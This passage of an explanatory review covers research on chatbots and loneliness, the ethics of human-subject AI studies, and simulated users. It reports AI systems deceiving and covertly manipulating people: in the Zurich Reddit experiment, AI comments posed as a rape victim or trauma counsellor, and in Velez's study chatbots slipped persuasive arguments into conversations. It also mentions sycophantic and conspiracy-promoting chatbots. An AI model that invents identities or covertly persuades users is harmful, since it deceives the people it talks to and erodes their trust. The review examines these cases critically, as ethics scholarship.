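The researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, together with current use, so the order of events is uncertain. The companion may have replaced friends, or people may have turned to a companion after their friends moved away. 404 Media describes another study that didn't assign people to use chatbots, in which researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. Greater chatbot use predicted later loneliness about as well as loneliness predicted later chatbot use. Dunigan Folk, who co-wrote the study, warned against calling this a spiral because other things may have changed in people's lives.

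Zhang and colleagues also lost 62.9% of their participants, mostly because people had left the website that recruited them. The heaviest users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers estimated each person's chance of returning and used it to adjust their results, but they acknowledge that this can't account for differences they didn't measure.

Their results also differ from those of *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a one-time survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by the same group. In that survey, people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, but more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. In the follow-up study, more intensive use was associated with lower well-being. Correlations can change when different people answer or researchers adjust for different variables, which is a good reason to prefer random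 assignment where possible.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | Comparison | Loneliness and well-being | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI or 1 | Less lonely without AI, well-being unchanged | More without AI |
| French experiment | Personal chats with AI or life as usual | Lonelier and less satisfied with AI | Less with AI |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of conversation | No significant difference in loneliness | No significant difference |
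| Kirk and colleagues | More or less relationship-seeking AI | No significant difference | No significant difference in a combined measure of loneliness and social ties |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral AI | No difference in mood | Equal time, but less satisfying |
| Zhang and colleagues | Heavier or lighter use, not assigned | Lower well-being with heavier use | Less with heavier use |

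The experiments that compared more AI use with less found a change in how much people saw each other, while those that compared different kinds of AI did not. These results are compatible, because if a cold chatbot and a warm one replace the same number of phone calls to friends, comparing them will show no difference, even if that number is large. Ibrahim and colleagues did include a group without AI, but that group was not asked about time with others, because it answered only the first and last surveys and those questions were in the surveys between.

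In both the French experiment and the deactivation experiment, the group that used more AI was lonelier and had less company. The results support each other because the experiments' likely biases differ. The French chatbot group had an extra task, while the people who gave up AI in the deactivation experiment had an unusual gap to fill. However, the French participants held personal conversations, while most of the Americans used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the two effects may have different causes.

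The conflict over well-being is harder to resolve. Zhang and colleagues found lower well-being among heavier users, while Zhao and colleagues found no significant improvement when people stopped. Three of the six questions in the companion study's well-being scale concerned loneliness, belonging and support, so a purely social effect could lower the whole score. A year of use may also have effects that two weeks without it can't undo, or unhappy people may be more drawn to companions. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning established companion users to a long break. But Kirk and colleagues found that people can become sad about losing an AI after using it for only four weeks, and those who have relied on one for years might find a break much harder.

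## Protecting participants, and whether simulated users can replace them

Researchers may have to expose people to harm to learn whether an AI causes it. For example, to test whether a flattering chatbot worsens delusions, they would have to give it to people prone to delusions, and the clearest result would be that some of them fell ill. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that AI researchers adopt protections from fields with more experience of such studies. Most of these protections also affect what a study can find.

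### Consent and screening

Informed consent requires telling people what a study involves and what could go wrong before they agree to take part, but knowing the risk puts them on their guard. In the experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for conspiracy theories in conversations with some participants, and the consent form told everyone that information in the study might not be accurate. Ordinary users get no such reminder just before a conversation. The comparison between groups is still fair because everyone reads the same form, but the AI may persuade wary participants less than it would ordinary users.

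Researchers can tell people they are in a study but be vague about its purpose. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* gives the example of telling participants in a fake news study that it is about news consumption in general. In the experiments behind *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people consented to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Withholding information like this makes participants' behaviour more natural, but it also means they consent without knowing everything about the study.

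Screening excludes the people a study could harm most. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on AI's influence over moral decisions, had 165 participants, none with a history of neurological or psychiatric disorders. Such a study can't show how the AI affects people with such a history.

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users are prone to psychosis, and the chatbot raises their yearly risk of an episode from 2% to 6% but harms nobody else. A trial that screens them out will correctly find no effect on its participants. The company doesn't screen its customers, though, and among a million users the chatbot would cause 2,000 extra episodes a year (50,000 × 0.04). Dropping the screening would not help much. A trial of 1,000 people would include about 50 who were prone to psychosis. If half of those 50 got the chatbot, the researchers would expect one or two episodes in that half and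 perhaps one in the other.

Researchers therefore have to recruit vulnerable people deliberately and find less dangerous ways to study them. They can interview people about what has already happened, as Purohit and Heuer did with chatbot users who have mental health conditions. They can also ask existing users to take a break from a chatbot instead of giving it to new users, or hold short sessions with a clinician present. But interviews can't establish cause, a break may be hard on someone who depends on the chatbot, and researchers can learn little from a short supervised session about the effects of using a chatbot alone at night for months.

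### Stepping in and stopping early

A distress procedure sets out what staff will do if a participant becomes upset or unsafe. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment on political persuasion that had instant alerts for unsafe exchanges. Stepping in after an alert protects the participant but reduces the harm a study is trying to measure. Suppose 20 of 500 people using one chatbot and 10 of 500 using another would have reached a crisis. If staff prevent half the crises in each group, the difference shrinks from 10 people to 5 and becomes harder to distinguish from chance. Researchers can recover some of the lost information by counting every intervention as an outcome, but they can't easily correct for participants who confide less because they know someone may be reading.

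A stopping rule sets in advance what result would end the study. Applying it means checking the data while the study is running, and each check adds another chance of mistaking random variation for harm. If researchers check five times at equal intervals and stop whenever p is below 0.05, they have about a 14% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless product is harmful. Requiring p below about 0.016 at each check lowers that chance to 5%, but more participants may then be harmed before the study stops. Estimates of harm from trials that stop early also tend to be too high, because these trials stop when the difference happens to look large.

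Individual participants need a stopping rule, such as leaving the study if their depression score rises by a set amount. If researchers analyse only the people who finished, the more harmful chatbot will look safer than it is, because the results will leave out participants it hurt. Researchers should count anyone who left under the stopping rule as harmed.

### Debriefing and people who never agreed

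Researchers who deceive participants should debrief them afterward by telling them what was hidden and correcting anything false. Everyone who talked to the AI that promoted conspiracy theories went through a corrective debriefing before leaving. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) told participants whether their persuader had been a human or an AI and gave them the correct quiz answers.

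Once researchers have corrected a false belief, they can't find out how long it would have lasted. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot present social media in a favourable light. This moved people's opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Researchers can reasonably wait three weeks to correct an opinion about social media, but not a false belief about a medicine.

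Chat logs also contain information about people who never agreed to be studied. Someone who donates their ChatGPT history may hand over a sister's diagnosis or a colleague's emails. Researchers can delete names and details, but may then lose what they need to understand the conversation. They can instead have software label the logs so that no person reads them, but then no one checks the labels, as in OpenAI's study of voice users.

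People can object to being studied even when their posts are public. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a retracted study of posts from a Reddit forum about schizophrenia. The researchers had anonymised the posts, but forum members objected that nobody had asked for their consent and worried that readers might still identify them.

### The University of Zurich experiment

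Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how chance decided which of three AI versions replied to each post:

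- A generic version saw only the post.
- A personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another AI from their last 100 posts and comments.
- A "community aligned" version had extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

The software wrote 16 possible replies and chose one by a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

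Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that the AI claimed an invented identity or experience of its own in 42.9%. The forum's moderators listed some of these roles in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions to the profiling AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

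The researchers defended the study by arguing that earlier experiments had paid people who knew they were being observed, so nobody knew how persuasive AI was in real arguments. They told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that people on the forum were already asking for opposing arguments, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI.

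The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that people did not come to the forum "to be experimented upon". They also said that the ethics commission had authorised values-based arguments, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That design is safer, but researchers can't tell from an archive whether a new AI comment would have changed the original poster's mind.

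Another objection is that the experiment could damage trust across the whole forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Even someone who never received an AI comment can lose that trust, so consent from every poster in the experiment would not have covered everyone it affected. This is a good reason to ask a community's moderators as well.

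The researchers were right that people behave differently when they know an AI is trying to persuade them, but their results were weaker than the realistic setting suggests. Posters awarded deltas to 18% of personalised comments, 17% of generic ones and 9% of community-aligned ones, compared with 3% of comments by human users. The researchers randomly assigned which AI version replied to a post, but not whether an AI or a human did. They also discarded 583 of 1,061 posts (55%) that were later deleted, and the AI's comments may have influenced which ones were deleted. An AI that can pretend to have survived a rape also has an advantage over an honest person that is unrelated to the quality of its arguments.

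The draft reports that users never raised suspicions about the comments, but Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts.

The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, they learned that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. It also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, so the researchers were responsible. Reddit banned the accounts used to deceive hundreds of people and announced legal demands. The researchers apologised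 and decided not to publish, so the result will probably never be peer reviewed. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also permanently stopped using the data.

Velez and colleagues studied covert persuasion with people who had agreed to take part. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot that the researchers had built, and warned them that they might encounter persuasive content. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly selected some participants, whose chatbots then slipped arguments against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, into conversations for eight weeks. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which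 moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade, and 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation in which basic income came up. If those people were unaffected, the effect on the rest was still only about 0.06 (0.034 / 0.60). The warning may have reduced the effect, and the experiment tested a personal assistant rather than supposed strangers on a forum, so it doesn't show that the Zurich results were wrong. Its method does show that researchers can disclose an experiment while concealing when and how an AI will try to persuade participants.

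### The case for simulated users

Some studies would be too dangerous even with consent, such as one that randomly assigned suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using language models to simulate users in such cases.

A simulated teenager can have the same conversation a thousand times, so a company can use it to test every new version of its chatbot. Real participants take each conversation in a different direction, which makes it hard to tell whether the chatbot or the person caused a difference. Researchers can also use simulated users to test situations that might come up once in a million chats, without anyone being hurt if the chatbot responds terribly. One example is a user who stops taking medication because of a delusion and asks the chatbot to help hide it from a doctor.

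Simulations have also had some successes. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, cite studies in which language models matched people's responses in economic games, moral judgements and choices of films. Studies often find that simulations come close to human results, sometimes predicting the direction of an effect but not its size.

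### Shopping with real and simulated customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users could stand in for people in evaluations of an AI agent. The agent ran on GPT-4o and handled customer service tasks for an online shop, such as changing an order. The researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, and gave them to people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

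On the hardest tasks, the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with Americans. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts with Americans. Across the six difficulty levels, simulated and human results differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The overall success rates were much closer, at 50% and 45.2%, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. A company that compared only the overall rates would have thought its simulation was fairly accurate.

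Part of the simulation's underestimate of success on hard tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8^5), so the agent could probably have completed some of the "0%" tasks occasionally, even with simulated customers. The choice of tasks can't easily explain the results on the 60% tasks. The agent averaged about 68% across all the shop's tasks, so repeating the simulation would probably have raised the success rate on the 60% tasks, if anything. But with only three tasks at each level, one odd task could strongly affect the results.

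The same agent's success rate also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. The simulation's average error was higher for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures from each group and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of those with simulated customers, compared with 24.5% of those with people. Human customers more often misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. A company relying on the simulation might therefore work on the agent's mistakes when it should be making the product easier to use.

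### Simulating reliance on AI

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tried to reproduce Rel-A.I., an experiment on overreliance. In the original, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, which expressed varying degrees of certainty, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. Wang and Hu gave language models the same choice. The table shows how often people and two of the models relied on answers about college mathematics.

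| How the AI's answer sounded | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Moderately certain | 58.5% | 35.0% | 48.8% |
| Unsure | 14.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

Both models put the three kinds of answer in the right order, so a designer could have used either to learn that confident wording increases reliance. But the size of the effect was badly wrong. Across all five subjects in the experiment, people's reliance fell by an average of 77 points between certain and unsure answers, while Mistral Small's fell by about 32. Its reliance rates differed from the human ones by an average of 22.5 points, the smallest error of any model in this version of the test. A company that used Mistral Small would have greatly underestimated how readily people accept a confident answer.

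Wang and Hu also tested whether the models could predict differences between subjects such as mathematics and law. Mistral Small's predictions were off by 8.3 points on average. Wang and Hu estimated that assuming no difference between subjects would give a smaller error, 4.6 points, and that repeating the experiment with 50 new people would give about 3.5.

This doesn't prove that better models would fail, because Wang and Hu used only freely downloadable models and none of the leading ones. They also had to reconstruct which questions had gone with which wording. But more detailed instructions don't reliably fix the problem. When Wang and Hu gave another model various personalities to play, its errors in overall reliance fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but errors about differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

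Simulated users also don't get tired or bored. Gröner and Chiou had GPT-4o and human participants edit AI-written summaries to suit a particular audience, while software tried two methods of learning their preferences. In the simulation, both methods beat the ordinary summaries after one round of edits. With people, only one method improved over time, and the people using it seemed to be tired and simply cutting sentences. The human sample was also unusually diligent, because the researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, either for going too fast or for leaving the first summary unchanged. Those exclusions may be sensible in a study of writing style, but researchers studying overreliance most need to observe people who accept an AI's text unchanged.

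The Oxford trial of medical advice was the test of simulated users closest to a real safety decision. People using chatbots did no better than the control group, and Bean and colleagues report that conversations with simulated patients did not predict the failures they found with human participants.

### Testing the AI or measuring the person

Simulated users are most useful for studying how the AI behaves, such as whether a chatbot starts to endorse a delusion after 40 messages or whether an update has made it worse at suggesting a helpline. A dangerous reply to a simulated user is still a fault worth fixing. However, a chatbot's behaviour depends on what the user writes. In the shopping study, simulated customers used polite expressions in 39.2% of their messages, while people used them in 19.9%. A chatbot that responds well to a courteous simulated user may do worse with someone who is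 angry, vague or drunk, so passing a simulated test is weaker evidence than failing one.

Studies with simulated users cannot directly measure how a product affects people. Researchers can have a simulated user chat with a companion chatbot for a simulated year and then fill in a loneliness questionnaire, but the score is only a prediction of how the chats would affect a real person's loneliness. It is only as reliable as the evidence that such predictions are accurate.

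To produce that evidence, researchers would have to compare simulated and human results for the same tasks and the same version of the AI. The comparison would have to meet several conditions:

- The human results must be new to the model. If it read about the original experiment during training, it may be remembering the result and not predicting it.
- Researchers must decide beforehand what the simulation has to get right. The correct order is enough for choosing which of two warnings to test on people, but deciding whether a harm is rare enough to release a product requires an accurate rate.
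- The simulation should do better than a simple guess, such as "no difference", and come close to the accuracy of a second human study.
- It has to be accurate for each important group and situation, since a good average can hide large errors.
- Simulated and human users should fail for similar reasons, or a company will fix the wrong problem.

Even a simulation that met all these conditions would need checking again when the product or the simulating model changed.

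Simulated users are most needed where researchers can't ethically collect human results to check them against. A simulation that predicts how people shop, or even how they check facts, may still be wrong about someone in a suicidal crisis. Researchers could use donated chat logs to compare what simulated users write in a crisis with what real people wrote, and to see whether the same chatbot responds to both in the same way. This would test how realistic the simulated conversations are, but it wouldn't show what happened to people afterwards.
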